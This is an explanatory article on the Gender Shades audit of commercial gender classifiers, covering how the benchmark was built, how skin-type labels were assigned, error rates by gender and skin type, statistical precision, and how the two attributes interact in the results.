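# Gender Shades and the use of skin tone instead of race labels in testing face analysis systems

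## What do face analysis systems do, and how were they tested before 2018?

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face belongs to a woman or a man. Their 2018 paper, *Gender Shades*, reported that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than any other group, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type, whereas earlier testers had mostly grouped them by race or nationality, if they grouped them at all. Researchers have argued ever since about which label is better.

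### Four tasks

Face analysis software does several jobs that people often confuse. The simplest is detection, which means determining whether a picture contains a face and where it is. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each face in a group before focusing, and it can do so without identifying anyone.

Classification assigns one face to a category, such as female or male, or an age band. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan and Grother (2015) give the example of a digital sign that picks an advertisement to suit the gender of the person walking past. The sign doesn't need an earlier photograph of that person.

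Verification compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. Apple's Face ID, released with the iPhone X in 2017, does this each time an owner unlocks the phone by looking at it. Searching a gallery makes the same comparison between one image and many, as when police check a still from a shop's security camera against their collection of mug shots. Older work sometimes uses these terms differently. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) used "verification" for deciding which of a set of people a picture shows, and "pair matching" for comparing two pictures. Scikit-learn's *The Labeled Faces in the Wild face recognition dataset* calls the two-picture task verification, as most writers now do.

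Verification and gallery search are forms of face recognition, but gender classification is not. A recognition program has to detect the differences between one woman's face and another's, while a gender classifier has to ignore most of those differences and detect what women's faces have in common. A program could do one job well and the other badly, so a high error rate in gender classification is not evidence of a high error rate in recognition. Newspapers mostly missed this distinction. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame, cites a story whose headline described facial recognition as accurate "if You're a White Guy", although the audit it reported had not tested face recognition. NIST's naming did not make the distinction clear either, since it ran both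 kinds of test under the title Face Recognition Vendor Test until July 2023.

### Counting mistakes

A gender classifier's error rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of faces labelled. In NIST's 2015 test, a program from the research organisation MITRE gave no answer for about 15% of the images, and the calculation excluded those images. Ngan and Grother warn that such a rule can make a program that often gives no answer look better than one that labels every image.

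A face recognition program turns each face into a long list of numbers (512 of them in ArcFace, a leading open-source system) and computes a score for how similar two lists are. It declares a match when the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. The program can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when images of two different people score above the threshold, which can let a stranger unlock someone's phone or bring up an innocent person's mug shot in a police search. A false non-match occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold, for example when a phone doesn't unlock for its owner. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that end in a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that don't.

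Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches, so neither rate is very informative without the other. In its security guide, Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's iPhone X at about one in a million. That is a false match rate averaged over the whole population. Some users in China soon reported that other people could unlock their phones.

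Averages of this kind can hide a great deal. Here is an invented test of a gender classifier on 1,000 faces:

| Group | Faces tested | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |

The maker could truthfully advertise 96.1% accuracy, even though the software mislabeled 30% of the people in group B. The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If the tester had used 500 faces from each group, the same software would have had an overall error rate of 15.5%. A single average therefore depends on who is in the test set as well as on the software.

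The remedy is disaggregated testing, in which the tester reports the error rate for each group separately. This requires someone to define the groups and decide who belongs to each. Race is a social category, such as Black or White, that people choose for themselves or that others assign to them. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, language or culture; Hispanic is the usual American example. Phenotype means a person's visible physical features, such as skin colour, nose shape and hair texture. Skin tone, which is how light or dark the skin is, is one part of phenotype.

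### Face recognition tests

Testers of face recognition had noticed differences between groups long before 2018. In 2002 NIST ran commercial programs on roughly 120,000 images and found women harder to recognise than men, and younger people harder than older ones. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) adds that the gap between men and women in that test was smaller among older people. In NIST's 2006 test, programs from East Asia did better on Asian faces and programs from Western countries did better on White ones, probably because developers had trained them on different mixes of faces. These were side findings, however, and O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues observed in *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance* that formal evaluations did not commonly consider population diversity.

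The study that later writers cite most, *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012), was mainly about how accuracy differs between demographic groups. The researchers had access to over a million mug shots from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, along with each person's recorded gender, age and race or ethnicity. They drew eight groups from the collection (women, men, three age bands, and Black, White and Hispanic people), with up to 8,000 people per group for testing and two photographs of each person. They left out Asian people because the collection had too few. They then measured how often each of six programs, three of them commercial, matched a person's two photographs at a false match rate of 0.1%.

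All three commercial programs did worst on women, on Black people and on people aged 18 to 30. The most accurate program's false non-match rate, the share of true matches it missed, was 10.5% for women and 5.6% for men. The rate was 11.3% for Black people, 5.6% for White people and 4.3% for Hispanic people. It was 8.3% for people aged 18 to 30 and 5.4% for those aged 30 to 50.

Klare and colleagues tested whether training data explained these differences in accuracy. Two of their six programs used fixed, hand-designed measurements of the face and had no training data, yet they too did worse on women and on Black people. The team also trained a program of their own on different groups. With balanced training, it was more than four percentage points less accurate on Black faces than on White ones. Training it only on Black faces raised its accuracy on them by nearly two points. The team concluded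 that training matters but that some groups were harder to recognise regardless. They suspected that women were harder to recognise because make-up can change how the same person looks from one photograph to the next.

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) points out that the programs behind those numbers date from before deep learning took over the field, and that other researchers cannot get the mug shots to repeat the work. The design can also hide differences between groups. It fixes the false match rate at 0.1% within every group, which allows each group its own threshold, whereas a system in use often applies one threshold to everybody. The test would therefore miss a group that has more false matches under a shared threshold. For that reason, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* leaves analyses of this type out of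 its comparison of Black and White accuracy. NIST returned to the subject in 2019 and, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), found differences between groups in most of the recognition programs it studied.

### Gender classification tests

Gender classification had received less scrutiny. *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012), a survey, found that none of the public face datasets it reviewed had been designed for testing gender classification, so researchers used ones built for face recognition or detection. There was even less evidence about the effect of race. Buolamwini and Gebru mention a 2012 paper by Farinella and Dugelay which claimed that ethnicity has no effect on gender classification, but it used only two categories, Caucasian and non-Caucasian.

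NIST's 2015 report was the main exception. Ngan and Grother tested programs from five companies and one university on 951,766 visa photographs and mug shots, split almost evenly between women and men. The best program, from the Japanese company NEC, was right 96.5% of the time. Every program did worse on female faces than on male ones, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Age also made a large difference. The accuracy of one program, from the German firm Cognitec, fell from 97.3% for women in their twenties to 74.4% for women in their sixties, as it mistook more of them for men. Its accuracy on men rose slightly over the same age range, to 99.4%.

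In the report, Ngan and Grother used the country connected with a visa applicant as a proxy for ethnicity. They acknowledged that this was crude, since a citizen of a country need not share its main ethnic descent. Accuracy still varied a lot by country for some programs: one scored 98.1% on applicants from India and 81.5% on those from Taiwan. Most programs did worst on applicants from Taiwan and Japan, where they mistook men for women more often than women for men, the reverse of the overall pattern. Ngan and Grother speculated that face shape and hairstyle might explain this. The report could not show how the programs handled African faces because, as Buolamwini and Gebru noted, none of the places in the comparison was in Africa or the Caribbean.

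Outside government, researchers relied heavily on a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released it in 2007 for work on face recognition, and others later proposed it as a standard for gender classification too. It contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people who had appeared in the news. Men appear in 10,256 of the images and women in 2,977, making the collection 77.5% male. Han and Jain estimated in 2014 that it was 83.5% White. This estimate is less certain than it looks because, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains, the demographic labels record how human coders perceived the people in the photographs.

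Buolamwini and Gebru cite a recognition system by Taigman and colleagues (2014) that reached 97.35% accuracy on *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), with no breakdown by race or gender. An overall error rate of 2.65% could include an error rate of about 16% in a group that makes up 16.5% of a test, if the system makes no mistakes on anyone else. This is only a rough bound, since recognition tests count pairs of images rather than people. The real errors may not have been so uneven, but the published figure couldn't rule that out. LFW's creators warn on its home page that it contains relatively few women and few or no people from many ethnic groups, that it is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and that they never meant it for vetting commercial products.

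### Crenshaw and the single axis

The idea that examining race and sex separately can overlook discrimination against Black women came from law, before any of these tests. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised this separation as a "single-axis framework". She discussed *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in layoffs based on seniority. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company, which they said would defeat the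 purpose of suing on behalf of Black women. Crenshaw argued that the law protected Black women only where their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men, and that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

She was writing about courts and politics, but a table of error rates can have the same gap. Klare and colleagues published a result for women and a result for Black people, but none for Black women.

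## How was the Gender Shades audit carried out, and what did it find?

The audit grew out of a small test that Buolamwini ran on herself. After giving a talk about software that detected her face only when she wore a white mask, she tried her profile picture on four demonstrations of face analysis software, as she recounts on the project's web page. Two detected no face and the other two got her gender wrong. She wanted to know whether her features were unusual or whether a larger group of people would get similar results. She gave a first version of the answer in the master's thesis she submitted to MIT in August 2017, and her paper with Gebru followed in February 2018.

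### Two existing benchmarks

A test by gender and skin type needs enough people in every combination of the two, so Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether two existing collections had them. IJB-A, a US government benchmark that NIST released in 2015, had pictures of 500 public figures. Its makers had aimed for geographic diversity and avoided using face detection software to choose the pictures, since a detector that misses certain faces would leave those people out of the collection. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for classifying gender and age, used pictures that people had uploaded to the photo site Flickr.

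One of the two researchers labeled one picture of each person using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatologists' scale with six skin types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. By that division, lighter people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose pictures were clear enough to label.

Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. The 22 in IJB-A were too few to measure a program's accuracy on darker-skinned women reliably, because a single mistake would change their error rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

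### Building a new one

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from the official portraits of members of six national parliaments. Parliamentarians are public figures with known names, and their governments post their photographs online under permissive licences. To get enough women, the researchers used the Inter-Parliamentary Union's ranking of parliaments by share of female members. They chose Rwanda, which ranked first, and Senegal and South Africa, the next two African countries on the list. Several Nordic countries were in the top ten, and the researchers chose Iceland, Finland and Sweden because most people there have light skin.

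| Parliament | Members in PPB | Women | Darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| All six | 1,270 | 44.6% | 46.4% |

The resulting dataset was far more balanced than the older collections. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. However, nearly all the darker-skinned people came from Africa and nearly all the lighter-skinned people from Europe. South Africa's was the only parliament with a substantial number of both.

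The portraits are easy for face analysis software because most of the sitters look at the camera under steady light with a neutral face or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru called this an optimistic sample and expected more errors on everyday photographs, though they didn't test that. Members of parliament also aren't typical of their countries' populations. In her thesis, Buolamwini notes that white people were 8.9% of South Africa's population, whereas about a fifth of its parliamentarians in PPB had lighter skin. All the members are adults, and many are presumably over fifty. NIST's 2015 test had found that gender classifiers were less accurate on women past that age. Gender Shades doesn't break its results down by age, so age may account for some of the errors on women.

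PPB has only one picture of each person, which Buolamwini's thesis lists among the benchmark's limits, so the audit produced no results about face recognition.

### Who decided the labels

For the thesis, one research assistant with no dermatological training labelled the skin type of every parliamentarian, following a chart from a skin cancer website. For the paper, three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled everyone's gender and skin type, and then a surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, assigned the definitive skin type labels. She too worked from photographs, although the scale describes how skin burns and tans, which a portrait doesn't show. The paper gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

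This uncertainty is why Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into two groups. If an annotator labels a type VI woman as type V, the results don't change, because both types count as darker. A one-step error matters only between types III and IV. By the thesis's labels, 163 of the 1,270 parliamentarians were type III and 54 were type IV, so about one person in six could be in the wrong group because of a one-step error. The researchers had chosen countries at opposite ends of the scale partly to keep that number low.

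The final labels differed a little from the first ones. The number of darker-skinned people went from 596 in the thesis to 589 in the paper, and the three companies' error rates on darker-skinned women changed by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The main finding is therefore the same with either set of labels. Merging the six skin types into two groups hides any difference between, say, type IV and type VI, but the results for all six types are in a supplement to the paper.

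Annotators assigned gender labels based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and photographs, without asking the parliamentarians. The labels "female" and "male" in PPB therefore mean that the annotators perceived a person as a woman or a man, and an error means that a program's output differed from the annotators' label. Buolamwini and Gebru called the two categories reductionist and said that they fail to address transgender identities, but used them because all three products gave only those two outputs. None of the companies explained in their documentation whether their product was supposed to classify gender identity or biological sex.

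### Running the programs

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, a Chinese service. Each let a developer's program send in a picture and get back a description of any face in it, including a gender. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their large investments in AI and their market share. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. They added Face++ to see whether gender classifiers did better on faces from the part of the world where they were developed, as face recognition programs had in earlier tests.

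None of the companies described the pictures it had used to train its product or reported the product's accuracy on any public benchmark for gender classification. Microsoft's documentation warned that its results "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The audit was therefore a black-box test, in which the researchers sent in pictures and compared the answers with their labels. Buolamwini explains in the thesis that they left every setting at its default, as a developer in a hurry might.

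The thesis also covers a fourth program that the paper leaves out, a free research classifier that its makers had published with the Adience pictures. It misclassified 22.2% of PPB, more than any of the commercial products. But it was more accurate than IBM's product on the members from Senegal (71.1% against 69.4%) and Rwanda (74.7% against 67.1%). These gaps could easily be due to chance because the groups were so small, but it is surprising that a company with IBM's resources didn't do clearly better.

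Some faces got no result, and the thesis apparently leaves them out of its error rates. It gives Microsoft's error rate in Senegal as 8.27%. No whole number of mistakes among the 149 Senegalese members gives that figure, but 11 mistakes among 133 do, which would mean that 16 members got no result. NIST had also excluded such faces in its 2015 test. Under this rule, two of the four demonstrations Buolamwini tried would have counted no error for her face, because they never detected it.

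### The error rates

These are the percentages of each group that each product misclassified, according to Buolamwini and Gebru. The numbers of faces in the four subgroups are calculated from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one.

| Group | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 566 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 704 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
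| Darker | 589 | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 681 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's and Face++'s each misclassified about one in three of them and Microsoft's about one in five, while each product misclassified fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would get about half of any group wrong. The lowest accuracy for any group was 65.3%. Buolamwini writes on the project page that some results were only a little over 30% correct, but that was the share of wrong answers.

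The 6.0% error rate in the paper's table for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is probably a mistake, because it doesn't fit the other figures for the same product. An error rate of 4.7% among 681 lighter-skinned people means about 32 errors. About three of those were on men, which leaves about 29 errors among 296 women, or 9.8%. The rate given in the thesis is 9.9%. The true figure is very likely near 10%, which still leaves a wide gap between lighter- and darker-skinned women.

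Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned men also changed between the two versions for no stated reason, from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper, a difference of about 14 men. New skin type labels can't be the cause, because Microsoft's error rate on men of all skin types also rose, from 0.9% to 2.6%. The program's original answers might explain both changes. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a web page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announces the release of those answers and says the group no longer gives out the photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them. Outsiders may therefore be able to recount the errors, but they can't get the photographs from the group to relabel the faces.

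Only IBM's product also gave a confidence score for each label, from 0 to 1. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people of both genders and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A developer could use the scores to discard doubtful labels, but darker-skinned women would then be left without a label more often than other people.

Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to offer more than that. A gender classifier typically computes a score and picks "female" or "male" depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. All three companies had set the threshold themselves, and customers couldn't change it. The programs in NIST's test gave their scores, so Ngan and Grother could work out the trade-off for a place that admits only women. If the operators wanted the software's "female" labels to be right 99% of the time, it would wrongly turn away 10% of women.

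### Two columns with the wrong headings

The headings in the original table of results may puzzle readers because the paper swaps two standard measures, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the true positive rate (TPR). The PPV, or precision, of the label "female" is the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. The TPR, or recall, is the share of women whom the program labels female. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus what they call the PPV.

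Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of the 566 women as male (about 61 women) and 2.6% of the 704 men as female (about 18 men).

| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 505 | 61 | 566 |
| Men | 18 | 686 | 704 |
| Total | 523 | 747 | 1,270 |

Gender Shades appears to have swapped its headings for PPV (precision) and TPR (recall). Recall for women is 505 ÷ 566, or 89.2%, and precision is 505 ÷ 523, or 96.6%, but the paper lists 89.3% under PPV and 96.5% under TPR. For men, recall is 686 ÷ 704, or 97.4%, and precision is 686 ÷ 747, or 91.8%, but the paper lists 97.4% under PPV and 91.7% under TPR. Switching the headings makes the figures match, apart from rounding, for this product and the other two. Buolamwini and Gebru's explanation also suggests a swap. They write that a high TPR for women means a "female" label is more likely to be correct than a "male"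 one, which describes precision.

The error rates are correct if read as the share of each group that the program got wrong. NIST had counted errors this way, and Buolamwini defines accuracy this way in the thesis, which also explains precision and recall correctly. The paper's best-known number, 34.7%, is the share of darker-skinned women whom IBM's program labelled male. Someone who relied on the paper's definition would instead think that 34.7% of the darker-skinned people whom the program labelled female were men. When the program labelled a darker-skinned person female, it was right 82.3% of the time.

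The mix-up does affect another of the paper's claims. Buolamwini and Gebru report that Microsoft's false positive rate was more than twice as high for women as for men (8.3% against 3.5%). By the usual definition, the false positive rate for "female" is the share of men whom the program labels female, which is 18 ÷ 704, or 2.6%. The rate for "male" is the share of women whom it labels male, which is 61 ÷ 566, or 10.8%. The rate is therefore higher for "male", because most of the program's errors were women labeled as men.

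### How precise are the numbers?

The most important results come from groups much smaller than the full set of 1,270 faces. If Buolamwini and Gebru had used photos of a different 271 darker-skinned women, IBM's program would have got a somewhat different share of them wrong. Gender Shades doesn't give 95% confidence intervals, which are the usual way to express this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 out of 100 repeated samples.

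For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. For IBM and darker-skinned women, *p* is 0.347 and *n* is about 271, which gives an interval of roughly 29% to 40%. The same calculation for Microsoft gives 16% to 26%.

Microsoft's lead over the other two on darker-skinned women is therefore too large to be chance, but the 0.2-point difference between IBM and Face++ could easily be. The paper also notes that Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, with an error rate of 0.7% against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. That ranking is based on about two errors among darker-skinned men and three among lighter-skinned men.

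The formula doesn't work when a program makes no mistakes, as happened with Microsoft's on lighter-skinned men, because it gives an interval of zero width. An alternative is to divide 3 by the number of people. With 385 men, this means the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.8%. Even at the lowest rate in the range for darker-skinned women (16%) and the highest for lighter-skinned men (0.8%), Microsoft's program would still be about twenty times as likely to misclassify the women.

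These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or unusual photographs. They are also calculated as if the parliamentarians were a random sample of a larger population, which they aren't. The real uncertainty about darker-skinned women in general is therefore larger.

Small groups are a common problem in tests like this one, because each added attribute divides the same people into smaller groups. *meval* (2025) describes a set of statistical tools for checking how models perform on different groups. To deal with this problem, the tools attach a confidence interval to every result and ignore groups below a minimum size that the user can set.

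### The South African check

The African and European parliaments had taken their own photographs, and the European ones tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. The programs' errors might therefore have come from poor pictures rather than darker skin. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone. Its portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and had the most consistent pose and lighting of all six sets, and its parliament had 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members.

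| South African members | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The error rates for darker-skinned women were about the same as in the whole benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that differences between the parliaments' photographs did not fully explain the gaps between groups. They added that darker skin alone might not be responsible either, since it may occur together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training pictures.

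The zero error rates for lighter-skinned women are less impressive than they look, because only about 27 such women were tested. A program that misclassified 11% of such women would still have about a 4% chance (0.89²⁷) of classifying all 27 correctly. That is unlikely but possible, so a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 11%. Face++'s score may not have been perfect. The same table implies that about 3% of the lighter-skinned South Africans it labelled male were women, which can't be true if it made no mistakes, and the thesis reports that it misclassified one of 24 lighter-skinned women.

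If Microsoft's program had the same 23.8% error rate on lighter-skinned South African women as on darker-skinned ones, the chance of it making no mistakes on the 27 lighter-skinned women would be about 1 in 1,500. So there was a real gap between the two groups of women within one parliament's photographs, though the South African sample is too small to show exactly how wide it was.

For darker-skinned men, the South African check leaves open the possibility that the photographs caused many of the errors. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on the 192 darker-skinned South African men, so all of its roughly 19 mistakes on darker-skinned men were on the other 126, most of them Senegalese or Rwandan. IBM's program showed a similar pattern. Buolamwini's thesis gives its error rates on darker-skinned men as 5.9% for South Africa, 21.4% for Rwanda and 24.4% for Senegal. The Rwandan and Senegalese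 portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which may explain the difference, although the men also differed in other ways, perhaps including how dark their skin was.

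## What does dividing people by both gender and skin type reveal?

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, but that alone doesn't show that the combination of gender and skin type matters. The products also did worse on women than on men, and worse on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned women would probably have the highest error rate even if these two gaps just added up. To find out whether the combination has a further effect, one has to calculate the error rate expected from the separate gaps and compare it with the actual rate.

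### Adding the gaps

Microsoft's program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Among men, darker skin added 6.0 percentage points to its error rate, and among lighter-skinned people, being a woman added 1.7. If the gaps simply add up, the program should have misclassified 7.7% of darker-skinned women. It misclassified 20.8%. Here is the same sum for all three products, using the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru published:

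| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Added by darker skin (among men) | +6.0 | −0.1 | +11.7 |
| Added by being a woman (among lighter-skinned people) | +1.7 | +5.2 | +6.8 |
| Predicted for darker-skinned women | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| Actual for darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Excess, in percentage points | 13.1 | 28.6 | 15.9 |

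Statisticians call such an excess an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the other. Chance can't explain it here, because the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about 7 to 19 points for Microsoft and about 9 to 23 for IBM. Correcting the probable mistake in the Face++ figure for lighter-skinned women would still leave an excess of about 25 points.

The excess is even larger in the South African portraits, which all came from one parliament. Adding the gender and skin-type gaps predicts error rates for darker-skinned women of 0% for Microsoft, 0.5% for Face++ and 4.1% for IBM, but the actual rates were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%. The predictions used results from only 27 lighter-skinned women, so the exact size of the excess is uncertain.

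Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, connects the audit's results with Crenshaw's remark that Black women's experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. The error rates for darker-skinned women do exceed the sum of the separate effects of skin type and gender. But Kong also calls the products face recognition software and the darker-skinned women Black women, although the audit did not test face recognition or group people by race.

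### Multiplying the odds

Two gaps can be combined by multiplying as well as by adding percentage points. IBM's program misclassified darker-skinned men 40 times as often as lighter-skinned men (12.0% against 0.3%), but multiplying its 7.1% error rate on lighter-skinned women by 40 gives 284%, which is impossible. Odds avoid this problem because the odds of an error, meaning the number of wrong labels for each right one, can rise without limit while the error rate stays below 100%.

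| IBM | Calculation | Odds of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.003 ÷ 0.997 | 0.0030 |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.120 ÷ 0.880 | 0.136 (45.3 times as high) |
| Lighter-skinned women | 0.071 ÷ 0.929 | 0.0764 |
| Darker-skinned women, predicted | 0.0764 × 45.3 | 3.46 |

Odds of 3.46 correspond to an error rate of 3.46 ÷ 4.46, or about 78%. The actual rate was 34.7%, so there is no longer an excess. The system seems to have made fewer errors on darker-skinned women than we would expect from the separate gaps for gender and skin type.

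That apparent advantage is weak evidence because it depends on very few errors on lighter-skinned men. IBM's 0.3% is one error among 385 lighter-skinned men. Seven errors would have made the prediction about 36%, close to the actual rate. Microsoft made no errors on this group, so the calculation would require dividing by zero. One error would have made the prediction 30%, well above the actual 20.8%, and two would have made it 17%. Only Face++ shows a clear excess by both methods. Multiplying the odds predicts an error rate of 5% to 9%, depending on which figure for lighter-skinned women is right.

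Epidemiologists know this puzzle well. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates it with lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding each exposure's increase in risk to the baseline gives 1.51% for people with both, while multiplying the baseline by both risk ratios gives about 5.8%. The actual risk was higher than the first prediction and lower than the second. Whenever two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so finding an interaction is not much of a discovery by itself.

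Which scale is better depends on the question. VanderWeele and Knol recommend checking percentage points when deciding where help would do the most good, because points translate into numbers of people. By that measure, closing IBM's skin type gap would prevent about 28 errors per 100 darker-skinned women and 12 per 100 darker-skinned men.

Odds are closer to how a gender classifier works. The program compares a score with a threshold, and the same change in scores moves many more people across the threshold if their scores were already near it. If bad lighting multiplied everyone's odds of an error by ten, an error rate of 0.3% would rise to 2.9%, while one of 7% would rise to 43%. Every product made more errors on darker-skinned women than the two gaps add up to. But the IBM and Microsoft figures don't prove that those programs had a special difficulty with darker-skinned women, because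 the same difficulty could have affected other groups less visibly.

A missing interaction would not refute Crenshaw either, because disadvantages that merely add up can still leave the people who have both much worse off. Some scholars have assumed that it would refute her, according to *Understanding unequal ageing*.

Common fairness measures don't reliably distinguish two separate biases that add up from a bias that exists only in combination. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, simulated loan decisions with different kinds of bias, and the measures they tried rose more in the first case than in the second. The 34.4-point gap that Buolamwini and Gebru found between the best and worst classified groups has the same limitation, since it would be equally large either way. One weakness of the simulation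 is that Kanubala and Valera define interaction in percentage points but generate the decisions with a non-linear formula, so two biases they intended to be separate can still interact by their own definition.

### A tilt towards "male"

Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. The low error rate for men is not enough to show that the program was extremely good at classifying their faces, because it had only two possible answers and labeled every woman it got wrong "male". A program that answered "male" for every darker-skinned face would get all the men right and all the women wrong, without being able to tell them apart.

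Face++ labelled too many people male, and the excess was much larger among darker-skinned people. Of the 589 darker-skinned parliamentarians, 318 were men, but Face++ labelled about 409 people male. It misclassified roughly 93 women as men and only two men as women. Of the 681 lighter-skinned parliamentarians, 385 were men, and it labelled about 411 people male.

A tilt like this raises the error rate on women and lowers it on men, so the program's excellent result on darker-skinned men may come partly from the same tilt that makes its result on darker-skinned women so poor. The tilt also explains why the predictions fail so badly for Face++. They estimate the effect of darker skin from the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned men. A tilt towards "male" hardly shows in that gap, because Face++ already labelled 99.2% of lighter-skinned men correctly and there were almost no errors left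 to remove.

IBM's program made errors in both directions, labelling about 94 darker-skinned women male and about 38 darker-skinned men female. A bias towards "male" can't explain the men it labelled female, so the program must also have been worse at telling women and men apart in the darker-skinned group, at least in these photographs. In the South African portraits, which were more consistent, the errors leaned further towards "male". Microsoft's program made about 37 errors on those portraits, all of them labelling darker-skinned women male.

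The difference matters for fixing the software. Moving the threshold can correct a tilt, although it also labels a few more men female. It can't restore information that the score doesn't contain. The three companies' customers couldn't move the threshold, as Buolamwini and Gebru complained. Programs can also lean towards "female", as most did on visa applicants from Taiwan and Japan in NIST's 2015 test.

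### The price of finer groups

Adding age, disability or nationality to gender and skin type might reveal more, but each added attribute divides the same number of people into more groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities to get 2,592 subgroups, about twice the number of people in PPB.

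Even a modest split makes the estimated error rates less precise. Dividing PPB's 271 darker-skinned women into three equal age bands would leave about 90 in each, and the margin of error around an error rate of 35% would grow from about 6 percentage points either way to about 10.

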